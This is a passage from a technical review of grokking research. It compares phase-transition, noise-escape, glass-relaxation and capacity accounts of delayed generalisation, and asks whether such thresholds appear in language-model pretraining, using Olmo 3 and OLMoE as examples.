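The data do not show whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In the main experiment, the lowest value of U tended towards zero as the modulus p grew, which points weakly to a continuous transition. In the second experiment, the lowest value became negative at the two largest moduli, which can happen when two phases coexist, as in a first-order transition. But the runs at those moduli formed one group instead of two, and a few outlying runs can also make U negative.

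A border at a fixed training fraction is hard to reconcile with other measurements of how much data networks need. The threshold measured by Gu and colleagues fell as the modulus rose, and Yuandong Tian's rule implies that it keeps falling. If the same holds for this transformer, the border cannot stay near 0.4 as the modulus grows. The limit on training steps might be keeping it there, since every run ended after at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At a training fraction of 0.4, this allows over 13,000 passes through the data at modulus 53 but only about 325 at modulus 397, so the networks with larger tables had much less time to generalise from scarce data.

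### Training fraction against weight decay

Bi and colleagues also drew a learning phase diagram for modulus 113, with the training fraction on one axis and weight decay on the other. A run counted as having generalised if its held-out accuracy averaged more than 98% over 40 consecutive measurements, or about 1,000 steps. Confusion, memorisation and grokking each filled a region, with grokking in a band between the other two. The band's border moved with weight decay. Comprehension was not the most common outcome at any point. Two companion maps show what share of the seeds grokked and how long they took on average.

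The moving border seems to contradict Varma and colleagues' finding that weight decay does not affect the critical dataset size. The 40,000-step limit could explain the difference, because stronger weight decay lets more networks grok within that limit even if the amount of data needed in the long run stays the same.

### Coexistence inside one network

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) predicts a first-order transition among the neurons of a single network. Its main model has one hidden layer and learns a function of 150 inputs that depends only on a single hidden combination of them, through a linear part and a weaker cubic part. Training adds random noise to every update and continues until the network's statistics stop changing. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the hidden combination.

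With little data or much noise, all the neurons have an overlap near zero. At the transition, some neurons have an overlap of about 1 or −1 while the rest stay near zero, much as droplets coexist with vapour. With still more data or less noise, every neuron has an overlap of about 1 or −1.

To test this, the group trained 200 networks at each of several scales, increasing the data, inputs and width together. The networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise level of about 0.18, and the change was sharper at larger scales. They learned it from 3,000 examples, whereas in theory infinitely wide networks, whose features do not adapt to the task, would need about 500,000.

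For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations for modulus 401 without training networks. As the noise level decreased, the mixed phase began at about 0.227 and ended at 0.175, and the error fell by about 30% in between.

The theory explains how useful features can appear suddenly, but not why they appear late. It describes only networks that have finished training, and it replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and held-out error. The theory would be wrong if, as networks grew larger, all the neurons shifted gradually together instead of splitting into two groups. Bi and colleagues found that runs formed a single group, but this does not refute the theory, because every run could contain a similar mixture of neurons.

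### Waiting for a push from noise

Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a network can be trapped in the same way, in a state that is stable against small changes although a better one exists. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the updates are noisy, and sooner or later the noise pushes the network over the barrier. The expected waiting time follows a law from chemistry:

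time to escape ≈ τ₀ · e^(ΔE/T)

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, τ₀ a constant, and T an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

They studied a linear network with three layers and 170 weights that had to learn two features of different strengths. From a random start, it learned both within about 10 passes through the data. To trap it, they first trained it with regularisation too strong for the weaker feature, then reduced the regularisation. The network then took about 5,500 passes to learn the weaker feature. When it started with neither feature, it took more than 10,000 passes and learned them one at a time. When they trained a trapped network on only 25 examples, its training error fell early, but its held-out error fell only after about 1,500 passes. This resembles grokking, although a linear network could not memorise those examples.

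Across five learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time followed the predicted straight line with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is less decisive than it sounds, because five points are few, and an escape time proportional to one over the learning rate, with no barrier, would still give an R² of about 0.91 at the same values.

The paper also gives two different regularisation strengths for the same results, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in the caption. By its equations, learning the weaker feature and ignoring it give equal loss at a strength of about 0.295. At 0.32, the trapped state should therefore have the lower loss, and the network should not leave it permanently.

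Ersoy and Wiesner make three testable predictions. Grokking should happen in at most as many stages as there are features, deeper networks should take longer to grok, and smaller batches or higher learning rates should shorten the delay. Liu and colleagues' toy-model phase diagrams already count against the batch-size prediction, at least when the decoder learns slowly, since small batches then led to grokking and large ones to comprehension.

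Noise may release some trapped networks, but a network can also grok without batch noise. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on x² + y modulo 67 using the whole training set at every step. The only randomness during training was a tiny disturbance added for measurement, which did not affect performance. The network still generalised after about 3,000 passes, long after fitting its training data.

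### Avalanches and critical exponents

Two other research groups treat the change during a training run as the transition. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrows a model of earthquakes. It takes the gradients (the changes that training is about to make to each weight) and links the weights in an artificial network of neighbours. Any weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of it on to its neighbours, which may set them off in turn. Wang measures how the largest such avalanche grows with the number of parameters N:

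largest avalanche ∝ N^D

Purely random gradients give D ≈ 1. In networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters that learned XOR, which outputs 1 only when its two binary inputs differ, D was 0.90 before accuracy jumped and 1.20 afterward. But XOR has only four examples and the networks trained on all of them, so there was no held-out accuracy to measure and no grokking in the usual sense.

In a companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) trained transformers with about 6,600 to 115,000 parameters on 80% of the addition table modulo 59. D fell from 1.12 to 0.92. The first paper describes this result as the identical signature, although D rose in that paper. The companion paper proposes instead that D crosses 1 at grokking from whichever side it starts. Networks that never generalised stayed above 1, as this proposal requires.

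The proposal predicts that anything that prevents grokking also prevents the crossing, so a network that showed one without the other would refute it. The crossing appears only after each run's time axis is rescaled by that run's grokking time. When Wang compared runs at the same number of passes, the networks that grokked showed no clear crossing. The rescaling is reasonable because grokking times ranged from 29 to 3,000 passes, but it means the crossing can't be found until the runs have finished.

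Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, treat grokking much like a continuous phase transition. Near such a transition, physical quantities follow power laws whose exponents obey fixed relations. The group trained 30 networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97, treating the number of training passes as the temperature and the squared weight norm as the order parameter. They estimated five exponents from the measured curves. They also calculated the exponents by arranging the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together, merging neighbours in pairs and measuring how the couplings changed. The two sets of exponents agreed to within 1–10%.

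The agreement depends on which parts of training Chen and colleagues chose to use. They place the transition at pass 145, where accuracy rose fastest, but the fluctuations in the norm had already peaked at pass 118. They also took each of the three exponents from a different stretch of the training curves. Bi and colleagues had far more runs but could not obtain stable exponents, and their estimates of one exponent varied from 0.5 to 3.0.

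The sharpest prediction is that different seeds should reach 50% accuracy at more similar times as the modulus grows. The relative spread in those times should fall by about 38% with each doubling of the modulus. Across seven moduli, the measured drop was 39% per doubling. A different rate at larger moduli would refute the calculated exponent.

### Slow relaxation without a barrier

A liquid that cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves becomes a glass, which then moves extremely slowly towards a more stable arrangement. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares memorisation to the rapid cooling and grokking to the slow relaxation. The training loss corresponds to energy, and a network that has quickly fitted its data gets stuck because almost no gradient remains.

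The group tested this by estimating entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that give a particular training loss and held-out accuracy. They used a one-layer transformer and arithmetic modulo 67, with half of the table as training data. Their sampling method reaches rare combinations of loss and accuracy by pushing the network away from those it has already visited. At low training loss on x + y and x² + y, generalising settings took up far more volume than memorising ones, and entropy rose all the way from memorising settings to generalising ones, with no barrier in between. On x³ + xy² + y, where networks fail to generalise in training, typical low-loss settings also failed to generalise, so more time to relax would not help.

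On the two learnable tasks, ordinary training stayed far from these typical settings until the network grokked. When Zhang and colleagues held the weight norm at 30, which removes most of the delay on addition, training stayed close to them. They also built an optimiser that steers training towards high-entropy settings. With it, the network generalised on addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the weight norm rose to about 175.

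They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, because they found no barrier and because the accuracy of typical settings changed continuously as the loss fell. Neither observation rules out a first-order transition. Two weight settings can have the same loss and accuracy and still be separated by a barrier that doesn't appear on a chart of those two quantities. And at a single modulus, even a true first-order transition would look continuous, because finite size smooths out the jump. Repeating the sampling at several moduli would be a fairer test. If the curve became steeper as the modulus grew, or if a barrier appeared, that would be evidence against the glass account.

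Chan and colleagues looked for glassy behaviour during training. They made copies of a partly trained network, disturbed each one slightly and measured how quickly their weights diverged. Copies made later in training stayed similar for longer, much as an ageing glass becomes harder to disturb. The network's movement over 20 passes also shrank from about 1 to 0.01 while it memorised, and to about 0.0001 by the end. When they randomly swapped 1% of the weights within a layer each time the network got stuck, it generalised after about 650 passes instead of 3,000.

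These results show that the network moves slowly and that disturbing it helps. But the network moved in an almost straight line while it was stuck, so the results don't distinguish the glass account from Musat's theory, in which weight decay moves a network steadily along the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly. That theory also predicts slow, steady movement that a small disturbance barely affects.

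*Generalization in Learning* (2026) also describes grokking as a drift towards higher entropy among settings with zero training loss. It notes that in the original experiments memorisation took about 1,000 steps and generalisation about a million, which is 1,000 squared. But this relation depends on the unit of time. If time is counted in thousands of steps, the two times are 1 and 1,000, and the second is no longer the square of the first.

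### What happens when the network grows

Finite-size scaling supports extrapolation only along the size variable that the researchers changed, and these studies changed different things:

| Study | What grows | Does it vary network size at a fixed task? |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | modulus | no |
| Chen and colleagues | modulus, for one of the five exponents | no |
| Rubin and colleagues | data, inputs and width together | no |
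| Wang | number of parameters | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | three widths, with the weight norm held fixed | yes, but without grokking |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | nothing | no |

The strongest evidence, from Bi and colleagues, is that the border sharpens as the tables get larger in a network of fixed width and depth. Language models also grow by adding parameters, and we can infer little from this result about whether the border would sharpen as the network grows.

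Even if the modulus keeps increasing, the trend can't continue for long. Bi and colleagues warn that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at moduli far beyond those they tested. A rough calculation suggests that it was already the bottleneck at their largest moduli. With 40% of the table modulo 397, the training answers contain about 540,000 bits. The transformer has about 500,000 parameters at that modulus, enough to store about 390,000 bits at the rate Song and Ye measured in similar networks. It could not have memorised its training data, so it could not have grokked in the usual sense. At modulus 307, the answers would fill more than 80% of its capacity, and memorising takes extremely long at that level. U became negative only at these two moduli, so the hint of a first-order transition may come from a shortage of capacity.

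The theory of Rubin and colleagues does make a prediction about width. In their main model, the transition occurs when one combination of settings reaches about 30:

u = n² · σ_a² / (σ⁴ · d · N)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the width, σ² the noise and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. Doubling the width alone halves u, so the network needs about 41% more data to reach the transition. The transformers of Yufei Huang and colleagues showed the opposite, with wider networks generalising from less data. The two kinds of network are too different for one result to refute the other, but even the direction in which the border moves with network size seems to depend on the model.

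Wang's transformers are the only networks in the table that grokked at several sizes on the same task. Wang used the different sizes to calculate D, but did not test whether larger networks show a sharper change or stronger fluctuations at grokking.

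## Do thresholds of data and model size appear in language models?

Language models are larger than the toy networks in the phase diagrams, and they also learn from a different kind of data. A modular addition table follows one exact rule, while a text corpus mixes many facts with patterns that hold only some of the time. Researchers have also found sharp thresholds in networks trained on text, but several of these differ from those in the phase diagrams.

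### Film reviews and enlarged weights

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, made an early attempt to find a critical data size outside arithmetic. They trained single-layer transformers from random weights to judge whether IMDb and Yelp reviews were positive. The networks were language models only in architecture, since they never learned to predict text.

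The group defines the critical data size as the smallest number of training examples with which a network fits those examples and reaches a chosen test accuracy. They hypothesise that a network will only memorise with far fewer examples, grok near the critical size, and fit and generalise together with far more. They call this hypothesis informal because choosing the target accuracy requires knowing how well the network can do.

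The experiments used the method from *Omnigrok* to delay generalization, multiplying the starting weights by ten, with a weak weight decay of 0.01. On IMDb, the network fitted its training reviews while its test accuracy stayed near chance (50%). After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%.

Most of that delay probably comes from the enlarged weights. At the group's learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone would take

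ln(10) / (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 230,000 steps

to bring the weights back to their standard size, and 350,000 steps to bring them to about a third of it. The length of the delay therefore says little about how hard it is to learn from film reviews.

The effect of the amount of data was less sharp on reviews than on arithmetic:

| Task | Full training set | Effect of the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 9,576 | below 50% test accuracy with 1,500 examples; grokking at about step 3,500 with 2,000; generalisation by about step 500 with many more |
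| IMDb | 21,072 | test accuracy rises gradually from about 67% to about 80% |
| Yelp | 352,232 | grokking with a tenth of the data, no delay with larger shares; using only a tenth costs about 5% in performance |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the change is smoother because the datasets are larger and language needs messier representations. Partial knowledge is also more useful for classifying reviews than for modular addition. A network that has learned only that "awful" suggests a negative review will beat chance, whereas learning half of the angle method for modular addition may not improve accuracy at all. The IMDb network was already generalising to some extent at 67% accuracy, so the position of its threshold depends heavily on the target accuracy.

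The group's last test used 6,500 examples of a biomedical question-answering task, PubMedQA, taken from a collection of tasks with written instructions. Generalisation again went from slow to fast as the data grew, although training accuracy fluctuated more. They call this instruction tuning, which normally means further training of a language model that can already write. Here they trained another one-layer network from scratch on a single classification task, so the result covers a third text dataset but not models that follow instructions.

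### Do larger models need more data, or less?

Zhu and colleagues also varied the width of their IMDb networks from 16 to 256. Wider networks needed more reviews to pass 80% accuracy, and so did deeper ones. On modular addition, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* found instead that wider networks needed fewer examples, with about 4,000 at width 32 and 3,000 at width 64.

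Part of the conflict may come from how each group defined its threshold. The threshold for modular addition, which follows an exact rule, was near-perfect accuracy, while the threshold for IMDb was 80% on a two-way choice where the best networks reached about 87%. Mild overfitting might lower a network's accuracy by a few percentage points, which is enough to push it below the IMDb threshold but would hardly matter in a task where accuracy typically rises from near zero to near perfect.

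The two groups may also have studied model sizes on opposite sides of the same U-shaped curve. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models of many sizes on a real dataset of 310,116 facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the others. Training loss fell steadily with model size, but after long training, test loss fell and then rose as models grew. Judging sentiment may need so little capacity that even a narrow network is past the bottom of the U, while a width-32 network trained on modular addition may not have reached it.

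Larger models in that study could match the best smaller one if the researchers judged each model at its best point in training. The larger models did worse only when they kept training and overfitted. A wide IMDb network might therefore need more data only because it trained for too long.

Initialisation is a third possible explanation for the IMDb trend. Enlarging the initial weights can make a network lazy, and lazy networks can need far more data. If multiplying the weights by ten makes wide networks lazier than narrow ones, that alone could produce the trend. All of the group's review experiments used enlarged weights, so they can't rule this out. Repeating the width comparison with standard weights would be a simple test.

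Training speed probably explains only part of the trend on modular addition. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula in which the time to grok depends strongly on the amount of data and weakly on width. The formula implies that a network half as wide needs about 10% more data to generalise in the same time, but the observed increase, from 3,000 examples to 4,000, is 33%.

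A researcher cannot safely extrapolate either trend to language models without knowing which side of the U-shaped curve a given model and task are on.

### Facts that have to be combined

Language models have to store facts as well as learn rules for combining them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of this problem with 2,000 entities and 20 random facts about each, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". An eight-layer transformer learned these single facts along with some combined ones, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". It then had to produce combined facts it had not seen, without writing out the intermediate step.

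With 7.2 combined facts for each single fact, the network fitted its training data by about step 14,000, but until then its accuracy on unseen combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. With a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data, so generalization was no longer delayed.

The amount of data mattered much less. When the group added entities but kept the ratio at 9, the number of passes through the data between fitting and generalising stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data is the critical factor, rather than its size.

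Their explanation extends the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues. Let A be the number of single facts available for combining and φ the ratio of combined to single facts. A network that memorises everything stores

A + φA facts

while a network that has learned to combine facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 2A. In the experiment, A was 38,000. At φ = 7.2, memorising therefore means storing about 312,000 facts and generalising at most 76,000. Adding entities raises both numbers in proportion, so the advantage of generalising doesn't change. Raising φ makes only memorising more expensive.

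The group presents this as a correction to the idea of a critical data size, but the two are compatible. In modular addition with a fixed modulus, extra examples likewise increase only what a memorising solution has to store. Facts about new entities also increase what the general solution has to store, so the number of examples matters relative to that amount.

The group kept 5% of the single facts out of every training combination, so the network learned them only on their own. It could not combine these facts even after two million steps. By tracing the computation, the group found that the lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife) and the upper layers look up the second (her year of birth). The upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, but training does not lead them to store one if that fact never appears in a combination.

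The same kind of network could compare two entities, for example by age, even if their ages had never appeared in a comparison during training. In a comparison, the lower layers can look up both facts at once, so one copy of each is enough. Sharing weights between layers, which gives the upper layers access to the same stored facts, also helped the network combine facts.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with a network whose layers share weights. It fitted its training data by about step 100,000 but needed a million steps to combine the set-aside facts reliably. When they added combinations that used each of those facts in both positions, the network succeeded within 300,000 steps and computed its answers the same way internally, so enough examples of the right kind can substitute for longer training.

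When the researchers added combinations in which the set-aside facts appeared only in second position, test accuracy still rose late, as in grokking. But the network no longer identified the linking entity (Michelle) before reaching its answer, and it later failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones. A network can therefore show a delayed rise in accuracy without having learned the intended method. Even networks that had learned it could immediately use a new fact only as the first step of a combination.

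Much larger models also struggle with simple combinations of facts after ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Each model then read a few sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to give Bob's year of birth directly. With three possible years, guessing gives 33% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining, which fits the finding that the mix of data matters. The comparison is loose because these facts were in the prompt, not in the model's weights, and the study did not vary the share of reasoning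 examples.

### Memorisation capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation directly by counting the bits needed to encode a training text with the help of a model. A text that the model predicts well needs few bits. To separate memorisation from general knowledge of language, they compared the trained model with a reference model that represents that knowledge. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 50 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it.

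They first used random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

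The figure of 3.6 bits is more than four times the 0.785 bits that Song and Ye measured with an adapted version of the method. They trained their networks with dropout, and the networks had to memorise one answer per example instead of whole sequences. Capacity in bits is therefore not a universal constant, so 3.6 is best treated as an estimate for GPT-style models.

On real text, models also memorised more as the dataset grew, until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation fell. Loss on new text rose as the data approached capacity and fell afterwards, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store each passage separately, it has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

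They write that "grokking" begins when capacity is full, but they use the word in a different sense. Each point on their curve is a separate model trained on a dataset of a different size, so the curve shows that models with more data memorise less, not that any one of them memorised first and generalised later. Grokking in the usual sense also requires a network to fit its training data, whereas these models start to generalise when they can no longer fit theirs.

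More data and more training had opposite effects in experiments with text diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), such models went from memorising to generalising as the training set grew, much like those of Morris and colleagues. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that, within a single run, the models generalised first and began to copy their training text later, after a time that grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

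Morris and colleagues studied models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but measured capacity only in models with up to about 20 million. They used the larger ones to test a prediction about whether an outsider could tell which texts a model had trained on. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the detection score was 96% with 19 million training sequences and 55% with 171 million, against predictions of 95% and 55%. Guessing would score 50%. These results support the view that memorisation of the average text decreases as data outgrow capacity, but they do not directly measure 3.6 bits per parameter at that size.

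### A threshold for each fact

An average can hide large differences between texts. Xinran Gu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text, and found thresholds in both the share of biographies and model size. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training data, but improved steadily once their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, remembered almost nothing at 30% and answered 80% of the questions correctly at 40%. They found similar thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

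Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mix, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still memorised almost none. In the phase diagrams of toy models, by contrast, a longer run can often move the border between memorisation and grokking.

The theory treats a model as a knapsack, to be filled with whatever lowers the loss most. Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears, while using the same space for web text has diminishing returns. If M is the model's capacity and the loss on web text is

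loss = C + A / M^α

where A and C are constants, then one more bit spent on web text lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if it appears more often than a threshold frequency:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A small model can therefore fail to learn a whole set of facts that would easily fit into it, because using that capacity for web text lowers the training loss more. If all the facts are equally common, they cross the threshold together, which makes the change sudden.

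The group measured α = 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but they observed an exponent of 1.152 for biographies. They also tested three families of released models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, on questions about facts of varying popularity, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appears in training data. Larger models could answer questions about less popular facts. This relationship roughly followed a power law, but the slope varied between families. These tests bring the theory closer to practice than any phase diagram of a toy model does, although page views are a crude measure of training data.

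The theory also predicts that removing training data can help. When the group kept only half of 1.28 million biographies and left their share of the training mix unchanged, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 37%. Accuracy was 40% with 56% of the biographies, but near zero with 62.5%. This effect is the opposite of a critical data size, where a network needs more examples to learn a rule. The biographies are separate facts, and the model needs more repetitions of each one.

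Similar thresholds appear when models learn some rules. Models trained on web text mixed with examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points also failed to learn the calculation when the model was below a certain size or the examples were below a certain share of the mix. The points were chosen at random each time, so the models could not succeed by recalling answers.

### Placing Olmo 3 on the map

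These measurements make it possible to place a real pretraining run on the toy maps. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of a family of open language models by the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters and trained on 5.93 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

7 billion × 3.6 ≈ 25 billion bits

or about 3 gigabytes. The size of the corpus in bits depends on how much of each token remains unpredictable to a model with general knowledge of language. One bit per token is a cautious assumption, equivalent to a model that narrows every next token down to two equally likely options.

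| | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 25 billion bits | 115 billion bits |
| Training tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Corpus at 1 bit per token, relative to capacity | 235 times | 48 times |

The estimate has large errors. The capacity figure comes from models hundreds of times smaller, and although the developers removed duplicates from the corpus, they deliberately repeated some of the best material. For example, they repeated a pool of 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages to supply 152 billion. Even if these errors together inflated the ratio of corpus size to capacity tenfold, the corpus would still be more than 20 times what the smaller model could memorise.

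This puts both models deep in the progression zone of the chart by Yufei Huang and colleagues, where a network has more data than it can memorise. The chart would then predict that the models first memorise part of the corpus without improving on new text, then begin to generalise while still improving on the training text. Generalisation could therefore be delayed, but this would not be grokking, because it would begin before the models had fitted their training data. In Song and Ye's account, grokking also requires a network to finish memorising before it generalises, and these models cannot memorise the whole corpus. Memorising it at one bit per token would take about 1.6 trillion parameters and probably many passes through the data, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model made only one pass.

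The four-outcome scheme of Liu and colleagues would label nearly every successful pretraining run as confusion. It counts a network as confused if it never passes 90% accuracy on its training examples, and no model can guess 90% of the next words in ordinary text. The scheme works for tables in which each question has one right answer, but a phase diagram for language models would need a different measure of whether a model has fitted its training data.

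The position of the whole corpus also doesn't determine what happens to its parts. Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute 2.5 billion tokens, 0.04% of the mix. At one bit per token, they would fill a tenth of the smaller model's capacity, so the model has room to memorise them. According to Gu and colleagues' theory, whether it does so depends on how often each fact appears across the corpus. Their two exponents imply that the 32-billion-parameter model should retain facts about six or seven times rarer than the smaller model can. The larger model scores 49 on a test of general factual questions, against 33 for the smaller one, which is at least in the predicted direction.

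A skill with few distinct examples could likewise be in the grokking zone even if the corpus as a whole is not. If those examples recur often enough, a model could memorise them first and learn the rule later, with little effect on the loss over the whole corpus. Detecting such a delay requires measuring individual skills throughout a pretraining run.

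## Does delayed generalisation occur when large language models are trained?

Grokking is easy to recognise in a toy experiment because the experimenter has a single task, divided into training and held-out sets. Language model pretraining has no such division. The training data mix web pages, code and books, and the model may learn different parts at different times. The tests also differ from the training task, since the model trains on predicting the next token but developers judge it on exam questions and programming problems.

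A third difference is that most pretraining runs make only about one pass through the data. Developers usually compute the training loss on each batch just before the model learns from it. If the model has never seen that text before, the training loss is also a held-out loss, so one cannot fall long before the other the way it does in grokking. The kind of delay seen in toy models is possible only for material that recurs during training, and detecting it requires separately testing the same skill on examples that do not recur.

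### The sceptical case

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is an edge case with little bearing on real applications. They note that researchers find it mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as the dataset grows, and that earlier attempts to observe it in realistic settings failed. Researchers had produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the starting weights, but the studies Jeffares and van der Schaar knew of that did not enlarge the weights reported ordinary generalisation. They add that grokking often looks less striking in the loss than in accuracy.

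The point about starting weights is well supported, because the film-review and molecule networks in *Omnigrok* stopped grokking when their weights started at the standard size. The point about accuracy is weaker, because the held-out loss also dropped suddenly in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Failed attempts to find grokking in realistic training are hard to interpret, since a delay in one skill would barely affect the overall loss.

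Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking is worth studying as a way to test general theories of deep learning, but they object to explanations that fit only the phenomenon itself. In a parody of such explanations, they count the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. The count closely tracks test performance in one example of grokking and one of double descent, so a measure can follow generalisation closely without explaining it.

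### Copying after the loss levels off

An earlier study, *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reported something like grokking in ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text and tested whether it could copy from its prompt. Each prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to produce the next six. Because the tokens were random, the model could succeed only by finding the earlier sequence and copying it.

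The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at about 15 billion.

However, a flat training loss doesn't mean that the model has fitted its training data. The loss on ordinary text flattens well above zero because much of the text is hard to predict. Lv and colleagues concede that their training loss does not show the saturation seen in earlier work on grokking. They instead measured how much the preceding text improves the model's predictions, and found that this improvement stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens. But a model can use the topic and style of a passage without being able to copy from it exactly. The delay may therefore be the time between learning this easier use of context and learning to copy exactly.

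Copying can also appear abruptly without any earlier memorisation. It depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as its induction heads formed.

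Lv and colleagues also varied the batch size and learning rate. The model learned to copy after about 38,000 updates whether the batch size was 32, 64 or 128, although by then it had seen four times as many tokens with the largest batches as with the smallest. A higher learning rate made copying appear sooner. They treat both results as signs of grokking, but many skills would depend on the number and size of updates in this way.

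The effect of dropout is better evidence. With 10% dropout in the attention layers, the jump came after 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, though accuracy then fluctuated more. Dropout normally makes training data harder to fit, so it is unusual for it to speed up learning. It had also removed the delay in Liu and colleagues' toy transformer. Weight decay improved the final copying accuracy but did not make the jump come earlier.

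### "Local grokking" in a model with 7 billion parameters

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a single pretraining run, using 10,000 training samples each from mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry.

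They count a sample as memorised from step t if, at that checkpoint and all later ones,

loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ

They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each area so that 20–25% of the samples counted as memorised before the last checkpoint.

This is a weak form of memorisation. Li and colleagues tested the effect of ε on the chemistry data, using values from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. A model that could recite the passage would give nearly every token a probability close to 100%. The "memorised" samples are better described as fairly predictable texts on which the model has stopped improving. Some may qualify as memorised before the model has trained on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that earlier work might have called it generalisation.

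To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions. In all four areas, accuracy began to rise steadily only after many samples had met the memorisation criterion. Mathematics and code needed many more such samples than the other two areas.

They found no global grokking, in which the model as a whole memorises its data and later generalises, and write that it "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They therefore looked for delays within smaller groups of data. They grouped training samples by the step at which the model memorised them, and test questions by the step from which it answered them consistently. They then used an algorithm to pair each training group with a test group so that the overall similarity between paired texts was as high as possible. In the four mathematics pairs they show, test accuracy jumped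 well after the training loss had settled, and the delay was longer for groups whose loss settled later. They call this local grokking.

The jump in each test group's accuracy follows from how the group was chosen. If a group contains all the questions the model answers consistently from checkpoint 7 onwards, its average accuracy must be lower before checkpoint 7 and high afterwards, even if the questions have nothing else in common. Pairing this group with training samples that settled at checkpoint 3 produces a delay of four checkpoints. Only the length of the delay is informative, and it depends on how the groups are paired. Pairing them at random would show how much of the delay comes from selection alone.

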